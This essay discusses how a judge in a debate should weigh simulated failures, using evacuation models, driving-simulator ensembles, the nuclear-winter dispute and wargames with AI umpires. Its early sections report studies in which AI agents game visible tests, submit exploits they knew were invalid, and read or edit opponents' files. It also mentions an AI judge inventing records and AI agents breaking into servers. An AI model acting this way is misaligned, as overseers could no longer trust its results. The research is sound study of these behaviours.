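Suppose the program's map ends at the motorway ramps, and the planner proposes to let cars onto the motorway a few at a time. Traffic flows smoothly and the motorway is empty at hour 24, but 60,000 people are still waiting on side streets that the program doesn't include. The plan is bad, but it passes the test that nobody should be on the motorway at hour 24. The planner can also assume three people in every car and leave out trailers and crashes.

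A planner may end up with such a plan without meaning to deceive anyone. Cole and colleagues scored the agents' work on cases the agents could test and on hidden ones. Scores were 18 points higher on the visible cases, on a scale where 100 was the estimated best achievable result. In software tasks, about one attempt in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden ones. Only a small share of the attempts involved deliberate cheating.

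More testing on the same cases didn't help. The researchers gave agents an extra hour and told half of them to validate every change, but that half did no better than the rest. In 80 of the 92 attempts that got worse during the extra hour, the visible score held steady or rose. So a planner adds little evidence by reporting that the evacuation passed the same 20 scenarios again after each revision. The judge should ask for scenarios the planner hasn't seen.

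A simulated failure can be more convincing when the planner has tuned the plan to do well in that simulator. After months of tuning, the simulator's errors probably favor the plan, so if the plan still fails there under ordinary settings, the planner can't easily blame the simulator.

### Rules that make exploits harder

Telling debaters not to exploit errors is the easiest rule to adopt, but it doesn't work well. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate of cheating in *BAITBENCH* by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. Roth and colleagues also found that forbidding cheating outright reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

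The debaters could agree on the simulator and the definition of failure before anyone runs it. This stops the critic from switching between a 24-hour deadline and a limit on queues, or from trying different simulators until the plan fails in one. Agreeing takes time, and the debaters may settle on a poor definition that they can no longer change. The simulator's bugs would also stay in place, so a critic could search for them at leisure. It would be better to allow repairs, provided both sides rerun their evidence afterwards. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hardening the test environment cut the rate of exploits from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But one repair may only expose the next error, as the carbon and solar-panel searches show.

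Equal access lets the planner rerun the critic's simulation and look for the fault. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which two AI debaters argue over which suspect committed a crime, using the same fixed pool of evidence. A simulator is harder to share fairly because it can produce new evidence without limit. If the critic can run it 10,000 times and the planner only 100, the critic is much more likely to find something useful, even though both have the same program. Equal budgets would cost more, and the simulator's owner may not want to release it. Even with equal access and budgets, the planner may produce hundreds of runs in which the plan succeeds without finding the error in the run where it failed.

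Debaters who share a computer may also read or edit each other's files. In two-player games, Roth and colleagues left files containing the opponent's instructions where agents could reach them. On average, the agents read the instructions in 17.5% of the series and tried to influence the opponent by editing a file in 3.8%. Debaters should therefore share the simulator but not their working files.

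A judge can use a full log of runs to see how hard the critic searched. Someone has to store and read the log, and a critic with a private copy of the program can still do runs that it doesn't record. The log must also contain enough detail. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that debate sometimes changed the accuracy of AI judges by about 30 percentage points. But the researchers' program counted unreadable first-round answers as votes for option A. Because they had saved the verdicts without the judges' full answers, they couldn't tell how often this had happened without repeating the experiment.

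If the runs came from a search for failures, the judge can't tell how often the plan would fail, even from a complete log. Sorokin and colleagues used several search methods to test the same driving software in the same emergency-braking scenario. About 20% of one method's tests ended in confirmed failures, compared with 60% of another's, because the methods differed in how well they found failures. To estimate the plan's failure rate, the judge still needs a fair sample of runs.

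Small changes to the inputs can show that a simulated failure depends on a coincidence. Debaters should first repeat the run unchanged, because the result may vary even with the same inputs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes lift-control software whose randomised search may send different lifts in response to the same calls, even in a deterministic simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found such inconsistent results in 1% to 5% of driving tests, depending on how it defined a failing test.

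The planner could then shift every departure by a few seconds. A jam that needs hundreds of cars to reach one ramp at once will disappear. The bug that counts parked families will remain, because the program makes the same mistake whether 19,000 or 20,000 cars turn off. The test won't reveal missing police either. Some real failures also need a coincidence, like the drone faults that occurred only after an unusual command at an unusual moment, and this test would wrongly cast doubt on them. It can also require many runs. Moving ten inputs up and down one at a time takes 20 runs, but trying every combination of high and low values takes 1,024.

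### Checking the failure without the simulator

A judge can ask the critic to explain the failure step by step without relying on the program. For the evacuation, the critic might say that 300,000 people at two to a car need 150,000 cars, and the roads carry 5,000 cars an hour, so the evacuation takes 30 hours. The judge can check this sum on paper, so a bug in the traffic program no longer matters, and the debaters can argue about two numbers that the police could measure. If the failure comes from the bug that counts parked families, the explanation fails as soon as the critic says where those 40,000 people are.

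*DriveFuzz* describes a detailed version of this method. In one simulation, a car turning left drifted off its path and hit a building. The researchers replayed the recorded messages and checked in turn whether the sensors had read the scene correctly, the software had interpreted it correctly, the planned path was feasible and the steering commands were right. The software had ordered the car to steer further and further left, but the simulator, CARLA, hadn't applied the commands properly. Someone who saw only the crash would probably have blamed the driving software.

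Such an explanation takes work, and some real failures don't have a short one. Thousands of drivers reacting to each other may cause a jam that nobody can derive on paper. A judge who ignores every failure without a simple explanation will miss some good warnings. The judging instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) are about as strict, since they count a solution to a maths problem as wrong if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. That rule may suit mathematics, where a proof should exist, better than it suits traffic.

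A persuasive explanation can also be false. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that argues against a plan by citing evidence for each step from the plan to a disaster. An AI judge gave it nine wins in ten simulated debates against human-written cases for a plan. But five independent steps that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all happening. A judge should ask how likely each step is if the earlier ones happen, and whether the harm would also occur without the plan.

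The judge may make the mistake instead. Elasky and colleagues report a case in which both debaters agreed that a program was correct, and it passed all ten tests. The AI judge ruled the program incorrect on the grounds that one line would corrupt the data in a special case, although the line above ruled that case out. It supported its verdict with two invented, contradictory records of what the program did. If an explanation depends on a calculation, somebody should carry out the calculation.

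### When is "you left something out" a fair reply?

Every simulator leaves things out, so a planner can always respond to a failed run by pointing to an omission. The reply is worth considering if the planner names the missing factor, has evidence for it from outside the debate and estimates how much it would change the result.

Suppose that in the critic's simulation 60,000 people are stranded, and the planner objects that drivers would switch to the old coast road. Traffic counts show the road could take another 500 cars an hour. Over 24 hours, that is 12,000 cars, or 24,000 people at two per car. The objection is fair, but it still leaves 36,000 people stranded. If the planner says only that people are more resourceful than any program assumes, the judge has nothing to calculate, and the same objection could defend any plan against any simulation.

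The planner must also accept that a missing factor could do harm. Drivers who leave the motorway may block side roads that ambulances need. Police may clear a wreck in 40 minutes on an ordinary day, but a tow truck may not get through when every lane is full of outbound traffic. The judge also has reason to be suspicious if the planner used the same program to design the evacuation and never mentioned the coast road while the results were good.

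A planner can sometimes fairly object to a simulator's prediction without knowing what the simulator leaves out. If it predicted too many stranded people in nine of ten past evacuations, it probably omits something that helps people get out. The judge can use the size of those past errors to decide how far to correct the new result.

The debaters could list the simulator's important omissions before the run and say what result would change their minds. A planner who can't describe any simulated failure that would count against the plan is using the omissions as an excuse, and so is a critic who says after every successful run that the simulator left out panic. An omission noticed only after the run may still be real, but the judge should ask for better evidence of it, because by then the debater knows which omissions would help their case.

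## What should a judge do when two simulators disagree?

A planner can respond to a simulated failure by showing that the plan succeeds in a second simulator. The judge then has two results that can't both be right and no majority to decide between them. Engineers who test driving software have tried a stricter rule of believing a failure only if several simulators agree on it.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, applied this rule to three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using the driving simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. A search program changed the shape of simulated roads until the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. The researchers then took a sample of these failures, ran each one five times in every simulator that the search hadn't used, and called it valid only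 if it recurred every time.

When the search used a single simulator, an average of 47% of the failures it found were valid, meaning they recurred in other simulators. When it used two simulators and favored roads where they agreed, 70% were valid. Part of that improvement comes from how the researchers counted valid failures. A failure from a two-simulator search had already happened in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while a failure from a one-simulator search had to recur in two more.

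The rule is also likely to exclude intermittent faults. A fault that appears in 90% of runs has only a 35% chance of appearing in all ten. Neither of the simulated failures that Fremont and colleagues repeated on their test track would have counted as valid, even though the real car hit the dummy in one of them.

Some of the disagreements followed a pattern. In BeamNG, but not in the other two simulators, the car often drifted into the left lane just before the end of the road, perhaps because of how BeamNG draws a road that stops. Sorokin and colleagues also trained a program to predict disagreements, and for one network it predicted them mostly on roads between those where the car clearly failed and those where it clearly coped. A judge should expect simulators to disagree about other plans mostly in close cases too. If an evacuation finishes within minutes of its deadline, two good traffic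 programs may easily disagree about whether it finishes in time.

The researchers assumed that a failure in all three simulators was a true defect, and didn't test this assumption on a real road. All three simulators showed asphalt, green grass and sunny weather, so none would have revealed a fault that appears only in rain. The researchers would also have counted an error shared by all three simulators as a defect in the car.

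Simulators can also agree too easily. For one of the networks, 99% of the failures that BeamNG and Donkey had in common recurred in Udacity, though for another network only about 26% did. The simulated car in Udacity steered less well than the others, and Sorokin and colleagues suspect that this caused many additional failures. If cars leave the road easily in a simulator, many failures found in other simulators will recur there, including false ones. A critic who brings a second simulator should therefore show that good plans succeed in it.

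### Two programs with the same mistake

Suppose the critic runs the invented evacuation in two traffic programs and it fails in both. As in the earlier calculation, each program predicts failure for 80% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, and the judge starts with a 20% probability that the plan is bad. Out of 1,000 plans, 200 are bad and 800 are good. If the programs' errors are unrelated, 128 of the bad plans and 8 of the good ones fail in both. Since 128 of those 136 plans are bad, the judge should think it about 94% likely that this one is bad.

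Now suppose that both programs take the number of people per car from the same survey, and that for 5% of plans the survey is wrong by enough to make the plan fail in both. Each program on its own is as accurate as before. About 128 bad plans still fail in both programs, but so do 42 good ones, 40 because of the survey and 2 by coincidence. If a plan fails in both, the judge can now be only 75% sure that it is bad, not much more than the 67% that one program would justify, because the programs share the number most likely to be wrong.

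If the programs are unrelated and the plan fails in the critic's but succeeds in the planner's, the same arithmetic gives 31%. A judge who has to decide immediately can reasonably use that figure, but one with more time can do better by finding out why the results differ.

Programs can share code as well as data. Udacity and Donkey both run on Unity, a commercial game engine, so the three driving simulators don't provide three independent results. Simulators that share an engine can still disagree, though. For one network, only 55% of the failures common to BeamNG and Udacity recurred in Donkey. Climate scientists have a similar problem. Modelling centres often build new models from older models' code, so ten climate models that agree may represent only a few independent calculations.

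### Would a regional nuclear war cool the whole world?

The longest-running dispute of this kind is about how nuclear war would affect the weather, which nobody can test directly. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from a war between the superpowers could block enough sunlight to cause freezing temperatures far from the fighting. They called this nuclear winter. In their main scenario, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), fires released about 225 million tonnes of smoke, including some 70 million tonnes of black carbon, or soot. They assumed that city centres held 100 kilograms of burnable material per square metre and suburbs held 30.

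Their climate model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. In the mid-1980s, other scientists used three-dimensional models in which winds carried warmth from the oceans to the land, and found a milder cooling that some of them called a nuclear autumn. This first big revision came from a better model of the atmosphere. The later dispute has been mostly about the fires.

Robock and colleagues, in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), simulated 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs falling on subtropical cities. The bombs had less than 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals, but the simulation showed years of cooling. Sunlight heated the dark smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where no rain could wash it out. Mills, Toon and colleagues, in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional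 nuclear conflict* (2014), simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 such bombs. They predicted the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years, with frosts that would shorten growing seasons by up to 40 days.

Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, then simulated the same war. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they found that significant effects on global surface temperature were much smaller than in the earlier simulation and lasted no more than five years. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

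Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, set out what each team had put into its calculation.

| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Climate model | CESM | CESM |
| Source of the fuel estimate | Population density of Indian and Pakistani cities | A suburb of Atlanta, Georgia |
| Type of fire | Firestorms, in which many fires join into one rising column | A mass of merging fires, in dry and stable air |
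| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Height of the soot at the start | About 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 12 km |

The teams used the same climate model, CESM, which makes their dispute unusually easy to trace to its source. Reisner and colleagues put 5 million tonnes of soot into their own climate simulation at the height the earlier studies had assumed, and got a similar cooling. The soot took 8.4 years to fall to 37% of its starting amount, compared with 4.2 years for the soot from their own fire simulation. So the teams disagree about how much soot gets high up, not about what it does once there. Height seems to matter more than quantity, since the two soot totals differ by only about a quarter.

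Any error in CESM would have affected both teams' results, so the experiment doesn't show that the climate model is right. Both teams also ignored the tendency of soot particles to stick together, which makes them larger and quicker to fall. Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, repeated the exercise with a different climate model, E3SM. With about 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the smoke stayed low and had no global effect, while more intense fires sent more smoke up and affected the climate more. This supports the idea that the fires determine the result. But the developers of E3SM started from a version of CESM, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from an unrelated model. The National Academies list reliance on a single model as a weakness of the predictions about the oceans.

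### Similar totals, very different fires

The two soot totals are close only because large differences cancel out. Robock and colleagues calculated that the Los Alamos fire simulation had about 9 kilograms of fuel per square metre over its whole area, and less than 2 directly under the bomb. The usual minimum for a firestorm is about 40. But Reisner and colleagues assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel turned into soot, or 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. Toon and colleagues used 20 grams in a 2019 study. A review of measurements from burning buildings recommends about 8 grams, and forest fires produce about half a gram.

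Using the figure for buildings would shrink the 3.7 million tonnes from Los Alamos to about 28,000, and the 5 million tonnes in Toon's smallest war to about 1.9 million. Better soot measurements could therefore lower both estimates and leave the teams further apart. The figure for buildings is also uncertain, because it comes mainly from small experimental fires. Cities also contain oil, and burning oil gave 39 and 53 grams in two studies of the Deepwater Horizon spill.

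Both teams said they were looking for the worst case. Mills and colleagues needed only harsh but possible assumptions to show that a regional war could cause a nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues were trying to rule one out, so each of their assumptions had to be at least as harsh as anything that could happen. Their soot assumption met that standard, and so did leaving the buildings standing, since rubble would have smothered part of the fire. Their assumptions of dry air and the fuel of an American suburb did not.

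Humidity matters because water vapour gives off heat when it condenses, and the heat pushes smoke higher. The National Academies cite simulations in which condensation raised the plume by several kilometres. But moisture can also produce rain that removes some of the soot, so including it doesn't favour only one side. Robock and colleagues also objected that Los Alamos had simulated just 40 minutes of fire, when the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

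A judge who chooses between the teams by reputation still won't know how much there is to burn in Lahore. Each side could also accuse the other of wanting the answer it got, since Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and Toon co-wrote the 1983 paper.

### What people can measure without a war

Fuel is the easiest of the disputed inputs to check, because surveyors can count what is in a building. The Los Alamos figure may be about right for Atlanta, since one American study, which the National Academies cite, put residential areas in the southern United States at about 8 kilograms per square metre. Using the figure for South Asia is more doubtful. Reisner and colleagues had concluded from satellite images that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, but they modelled Atlanta partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target.

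Toon and colleagues' method also has a weakness. They started from about 11 tonnes of burnable material per person in rich countries and half that in poorer ones, but other researchers found from 3 to 38 tonnes per person in Washington, DC, depending on land use.

Researchers have made a few direct measurements in the region. In 1991 and 1992, surveyors found an average of 30 kilograms of burnable material per square metre of floor in 35 residential buildings in Kanpur, in northern India. Comparing this with the firestorm minimum requires knowing how much floor there is per square metre of city. If three-storey buildings cover a third of the ground, there are 30 kilograms per square metre of city, which is too little for a firestorm. If four-storey buildings cover half of it, there are 60, which is enough. So this survey alone can't settle the matter. It would help to know how tall the buildings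 are and how much ground they cover, and a city's planning office may already have some of these figures.

The minimum of 40 is itself uncertain because it comes from an estimate of the fuel in one city, Hiroshima. Nagasaki had a smaller fire and no firestorm. The likely reasons include a lack of fuel and hills that shielded buildings from the heat, so even a perfect survey would leave some doubt about which cities would burn like Hiroshima.

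The height that smoke reaches is harder to check, but large wildfires offer a partial test. The National Academies used satellite measurements of the Australian fires of 2019–20 to estimate that they produced 7.5 million tonnes of smoke at the ground, give or take 5 million, and put 1.1 million tonnes in the stratosphere, give or take 0.9 million. It calculated that about 28% of the smoke had reached the stratosphere, give or take 27 percentage points. Dividing the central estimate for the stratosphere by the one for the ground gives only 15%. The published figure is higher because it averages many random draws from the two ranges, and draws with very little smoke at the ground produce very high percentages. Whichever figure is used, the measurement is consistent with almost any share from nearly none to half.

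The same fires did show that sunlight can lift smoke in the way Robock and colleagues had described. Between January and March 2020, satellites followed a mass of Australian smoke as it rose from 14 to 30 kilometres. But a simulation matched the observed rise when soot made up only about 2.5% of the smoke. Some simulations of nuclear war have treated the smoke as pure soot, which absorbs more sunlight and would climb faster and higher. The share of soot in smoke from burning cities would be somewhere between the two, but nobody has measured it well.

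### What the National Academies asked for

The US Congress ordered the National Academies study, and its committee reviewed the research without running its own simulations. The committee did not side with either team. It concluded that nobody can precisely predict the consequences of any particular nuclear war, because data are missing and the models are untested. It identified the fires and their emissions as one of the most uncertain stages. It also thought it unlikely that every explosion would start a mass fire, although many studies assume this.

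Most of what the committee requested could be done in peacetime. It wanted maps of burnable material in cities around the world, including what the buildings are made of and what people keep in them. It asked for experiments on how fires start and spread, including in rubble. It also wanted researchers to work with fire services to measure the smoke from real urban and suburban fires. It recommended that modellers vary the amount, height and composition of the smoke in their simulations instead of picking one value for each. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the launch, the Academies also urged researchers to spend less effort on extreme cases.

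The committee also proposed comparison projects in which several teams run the same cases through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. If every model starts with the same smoke, any differences in the cooling must come from the models. These comparisons would expose errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that all the models share. A few months after the study appeared, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still described scientists as divided.

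### Finding the number to measure

A judge can ask the debaters to identify the assumptions that make their simulators disagree. Suppose a city must be evacuated within 24 hours, and the critic's traffic program shows the evacuation taking 30 hours while the planner's shows 23. The critic assumed two people per car and roads that carry 5,000 cars an hour, while the planner assumed 2.5 people per car and 5,200 cars an hour.

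The debaters should first run their programs with each other's assumptions. The critic's program gives 24 hours with the planner's 2.5 people per car, and the planner's program gives 29 hours with the critic's two. The number of people per car accounts for about six of the seven hours of disagreement, and the roads account for the other hour. The judge doesn't need to decide which program is better overall, and arguing about how realistically either one models junctions would waste the judge's time.

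The police can then count people in cars leaving ahead of a smaller storm, as the National Academies would have surveyors count what is in buildings. Before the count, the debaters can work out and agree on what each result would mean, so that neither can dismiss it afterwards. Below about 2.4 people per car, the plan fails in both programs, and from 2.5 upwards it succeeds in both. In between, the programs still disagree, and the debaters would also have to measure the flow of cars.

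If the programs still give different results after they receive the same inputs, the cause is in the code. The debaters can then use the halving method of Irving and colleagues to find when the two simulated cities began to diverge. This is quick if one program suddenly closes a ramp, but less useful if small differences build up all day.

Sometimes nobody can measure the deciding assumption in advance, such as whether drivers will obey the police with a hurricane a few hours away. The judge can then at least say what the decision depends on, and may prefer a version of the plan that works under either assumption. If the police count 2.2 people per car, so that the plan now fails in both programs, the judge should still ask what the programs have in common. If neither includes the residents who leave before the order, both could be wrong in the same direction.

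## What can a wargame show about a plan?

Before running a traffic program, its makers have to decide whether the simulated drivers will obey the police in a hurricane, so a judge can't learn from it whether real drivers would. In a wargame, the players make such decisions, and an opposing player may think of a move that neither the planner nor a programmer considered. But the people running the game still decide what each move achieves, so their decisions may be the reason a plan fails in the game.

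### From scenario to review

In an invented example, Red is blockading an island, and its enemy, Blue, plans to send supplies. Twelve cargo ships with naval escorts must reach the island's only deep harbour within 30 days. The organisers write a scenario giving the date, the forces, and what each side wants and knows. They put Blue's players in one room and Red's in another, while a third group, control, runs the game.

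Each turn stands for three days. Blue orders all twelve ships to sail together. Red's players decide that the escorts are too strong to attack, and send two fishing boats to drop mines at the harbour mouth at night. Control, which adjudicates, rules that the boats get through and that a mine sinks the first cargo ship in the channel. The wreck blocks the way in, and on day 30 the other eleven ships are still waiting outside.

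Afterwards the players and organisers review what happened. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, suggests treating the record as artificial military history. Analysts should trace each event back to the players' decisions and the umpires' rulings, because a list of simulated events means little on its own. In the convoy game, Blue chose to send every ship together, Red chose mines, and control ruled that the small boats got past the patrols. Real commanders could make the same two choices, but the ruling is a claim about how well patrols spot small boats at night, and the critic needs separate evidence for it.

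Some events that people call wargames have no opponent. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), a commentary by the researcher Yuna Huh Wong, asks whether at least two opposing sides had an equal chance to affect the outcome through their decisions, and how much time people spent playing their roles rather than commenting as experts. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, says that an event was not truly a wargame if its only data are the participants' remarks. If a critic says that experts wargamed the convoy and it failed, the judge should ask who played the opponent and what the opponent did. If nobody did, the critic has a panel's opinion, which may be correct but is a different kind of evidence from the result of a wargame.

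### Who decides what a move achieves?

In the 1820s, umpires of the early Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel decided the results of moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, according to Epstein's *Thumb on the scale* (2026), many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Wargamers still use both approaches, and a mixture of the two. The table applies the Naval War College's definitions, which Epstein quotes, to the fishing boats.

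| Adjudication | What decides the result | In the convoy game |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Fixed rules and data | A table gives each boat a 60% chance of passing the patrols, and control rolls a die |
| Semi-rigid | Fixed rules, which the lead adjudicator may overrule | Control lowers the 60% to 40% because Blue has doubled its patrols |
| Free | The umpires' professional judgement | Experienced officers discuss the move and rule that the boats get through |

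Rigid rules apply equally to both sides, and nobody can bend them to get a particular ending. Rubel thinks analysts can learn by working backwards from the result if the rules represent reality well. But the 60% may be wrong, or the rulebook may not mention fishing boats. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, adds that strict rules can simplify a scenario until it is unrealistic, and that following them can take up most of the players' attention.

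An unlikely run of dice rolls can also decide a wargame. In a board game that Rubel describes, a small Red force scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die. It rolled four or five hits in a row and crippled a much larger Blue fleet. A Blue player complained that this was a dice game. The chance of five such rolls in a row is 0.2^5, or about three in 10,000. Designers often use dice to represent everything the game leaves out, such as a brilliant captain or a careless operator. Rubel objects that such factors would line up in one side's favor even less often than the dice do. A critic who presents a defeat like Blue's to a judge as evidence against a plan should also report the rolls.

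Free adjudication handles unforeseen moves better, but umpires may have reasons to prefer one result. If the sponsor wants to study how Blue unloads supplies, control can't let the mines close the harbour on day six, so it may rule that Blue found them. Rubel says that control sometimes works backwards like this, inventing plausible battles that lead to the situation it needs. He concludes that freely adjudicated games can expose defects in a plan but can't show who would win.

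He gives an example, which he admits is contrived, of two games in which several ships of the same new type sink. Someone who only counted the sinkings might conclude that the ship is vulnerable. Only the first game gives evidence about the ship, because its umpires were testing the ship's defences. In the second, the umpires sank ships to create reports, so that they could test how commanders handled them. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming researcher whom Epstein cites, argues that the adjudicator is a game's dominant player, and that analysts should study the adjudicator's behaviour like any other player's. A judge in a debate can do this by reading the reason for each important ruling, if the umpires recorded it.

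### Can a game test a claim about a plan?

Wargamers disagree about what their games prove, but none of the main positions holds that one game can settle whether a plan would fail. Rubel is wary because wargaming has no accepted standards for telling a good game from a bad one. A badly made game can look impressive and still produce what he calls "valid-looking garbage". He thinks a good game produces real but conditional knowledge. This knowledge indicates what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects, and applying it takes judgement.

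A working group of wargamers proposed some minimum conditions in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017). The sponsor's objectives should suit a game and shape its design, the players should follow that design, and the reporting should be honest and complete. The group called its definitions necessary but insufficient. The convoy game, for example, could meet all three conditions and still use a table that greatly overrates fishing boats.

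Wong's commentary gives less weight to a plan's success in a wargame than to its failure. A plan that works in a game may still fail in reality, since no game includes every important factor and the same players might get a different result the next day. A failure can be evidence against a theory if the scenario is plausible and the sequence of events believable, though Wong adds that this depends heavily on the rules and on how well people played. As with a single simulator run, one believable game in which mines stop the convoy refutes the claim that nothing can stop it, but is only weak evidence against the claim that it will probably arrive.

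In *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, a US Air War College paper, Murphy (2017) argues that games can help test hypotheses in general. Rubel had objected that games differ too much in purpose and design for anyone to pool their results, and that players do things they wouldn't do in a real war. Murphy replies that the same objections would rule out comparative case studies and much of behavioral psychology. In his view, people who reject games as evidence are asking for proof, which no single experiment supplies in any science. A game gives some evidence for or against a claim, which researchers should combine with everything else they know.

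Murphy is right that evidence needn't be conclusive, but his comparison fits the players' decisions better than the outcomes. A psychologist who studies decisions watches people decide, and so does someone who watches Blue's players choose a single convoy. But nobody observed the cargo ship sinking. A table or an umpire determined that result, so its value as evidence depends on how reliable the table or umpire is. Rubel makes a similar distinction. He says that when a game is about how headquarters communicate, the players really do communicate, and researchers can treat those results as experimental data even though the battles are simulated.

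*The Use and Abuse of War Games* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes passages from Charles Edward Gehrke's *What War Games Actually Teach*, an article in the autumn 2026 issue of the Naval War College Review. In them, Gehrke calls it a category error to use games as predictive tools. He argues that models try to isolate variables, whereas games deliberately combine political, military and human factors. Players practise recognising threats and get a better sense of which of their assumptions are fragile. The most valuable moments, in his view, are surprises, such as when a strategy that looked sound on slides fails once someone resists it.

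On this view, the convoy game succeeded by showing Blue's planners that they had assumed an open harbour. The plan relies on that assumption however likely mines are, and a critic can fairly point this out but can't infer from it a 70% chance of failure. A judge who only reads a report of the game also misses much of what Gehrke values, because the players learned it by playing.

Some of a wargame's findings can be checked without relying on the game that produced them. Rubel mentions a homeland security game in which a state's emergency managers learned that they had to request federal help formally, rather than expect it to arrive. Another game showed that none of the US military services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences for an early airborne assault. Anyone could check the first finding against the law and the second largely against budgets and inventories. If the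 critic of the convoy says that Blue has only two minesweepers and both are in dry dock, the judge can verify that without trusting the game's controllers, dice or players.

### Could an opponent do it, and would they?

A critic who says that Red could stop the convoy needs to show that a workable counter-move exists. One game can show this if Red really has the boats and mines, control's ruling was realistic and Blue played sensibly. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a loss caused by poor play is better evidence about the players than about the plan. Rubel recalls that in Cold War games Blue's players often lost groups of landing ships because they had left them in exposed positions, with no tactical commander there to protest and no real sailors on board.

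A critic who ran 30 traffic simulations and reported only the worst misled the judge, because nobody picks the weather or the number of trailers to spoil an evacuation. An enemy, however, chooses moves to make the plan fail. If Red's players consider 30 ways to stop the convoy and use the best one, they are doing what a real Red would do, so the judge has less reason to discount the result. But the players may also find a loophole. If the rules don't limit how many mines a fishing boat can carry, a clever player will load it with 500, which no real navy could do.

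*Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, published by the Center for International Maritime Security, describes a wargame in which Red countered a landing by concentrating missile attacks on the amphibious ships, which can put troops ashore over a beach. The amphibious ships never reached the beaches, and the transport ships carrying the army, which needed a working port, were left with nowhere to unload. The game exposed this dependency, and a judge can check it from a description of the ships. It is much harder to check how many missiles would get through, and whether an enemy would launch them is a separate question.

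To predict that Red would lay the mines, the critic must argue that Red's leaders would think of it, expect it to work, prefer it to the alternatives and accept the consequences. A drifting mine might sink a neutral ship and bring another country into the war. The players don't have to live with what happens after the last turn, so Rubel expects them to take more risks than real commanders would. In the podcast episode *Can War Games Predict Wars?*, Schneider and Kofman (2026) also discuss how political will tends to get lost in games.

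Suppose that the mines would stop the convoy 70% of the time if Red laid them, and that other problems would stop it 10% of the time if Red didn't. If u is the probability that Red would lay them, then

P(failure) = 0.7u + 0.1(1 − u)

The plan has a 16% chance of failing if u is 0.1, 40% if u is 0.5 and 64% if u is 0.9. The game is mainly evidence about the 0.7, and it is evidence about u only through the players' reasons for their choices. Rubel argues in *Whispers from Wargames About the Gray Zone* (War on the Rocks) that games can reveal the incentives built into a situation, and that this is enough to inform a plan. If Red's players chose mines because the escorts made any direct attack hopeless, a real commander would face the same incentive. If they chose mines to see whether the rules allowed them, their choice is not evidence about u.

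Blue may not need to know u, the chance that Red uses mines, to decide whether to amend the plan. Suppose sending a minesweeper ahead cuts the chance of failure if Red uses mines from 0.7 to 0.2. The overall chance of failure then falls from 16% to 11% even when Red is unlikely to use mines, and from 64% to 19% when Red is likely to, which could be worth one ship. But Red can respond to the minesweeper too, perhaps by sinking it first, so Blue should play the revised plan against an opponent who knows about the change. A critic who finds a workable counter-move has therefore given Blue a good reason to amend the plan, which is often better than dropping it.

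### The same umpire, asked twice

AI models have begun to act as umpires. A few Army War College seminars recently used language models to speed up adjudication, according to War Room. Epstein tested how consistently such umpires rule, using 378 actions from nine runs of a game. The game was about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The players followed a script, so they never reacted to a ruling. Each action came with the player's own estimate of its chance of success and a list of arguments for and against. The adjudicator turned these into a target number and a bonus, and the action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the bonus reached the target.

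Epstein kept every die roll fixed and changed only the adjudication. In one case a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. Under the game's rulebook, the target was 9 and the bonus was 2, so the action succeeded with 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 with no bonus, and the same roll failed. The action had a 70% chance of success under the rulebook and 45% under Gemini's ruling. The two rulings would have differed only on rolls from 7 to 11.

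Epstein then had the same AI umpires rule on the same actions again. This is how many outcomes changed:

| AI umpire | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Epstein expected an umpire who starts from the rulebook's number to vary less than one who starts from nothing. But the AI umpires weren't simply copying the rulebook. Opus was more consistent than Gemini, although Opus kept the rulebook's target in only 16% of its semi-rigid rulings and Gemini kept it in 93%. Replacing one model with the other changed 7.7% of outcomes under semi-rigid rules and 17.5% under free ones. These rates are only about three percentage points higher than when the same model ruled again, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. A critic who uses a second AI umpire to confirm a free ruling should first show how often the original umpire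 repeats it.

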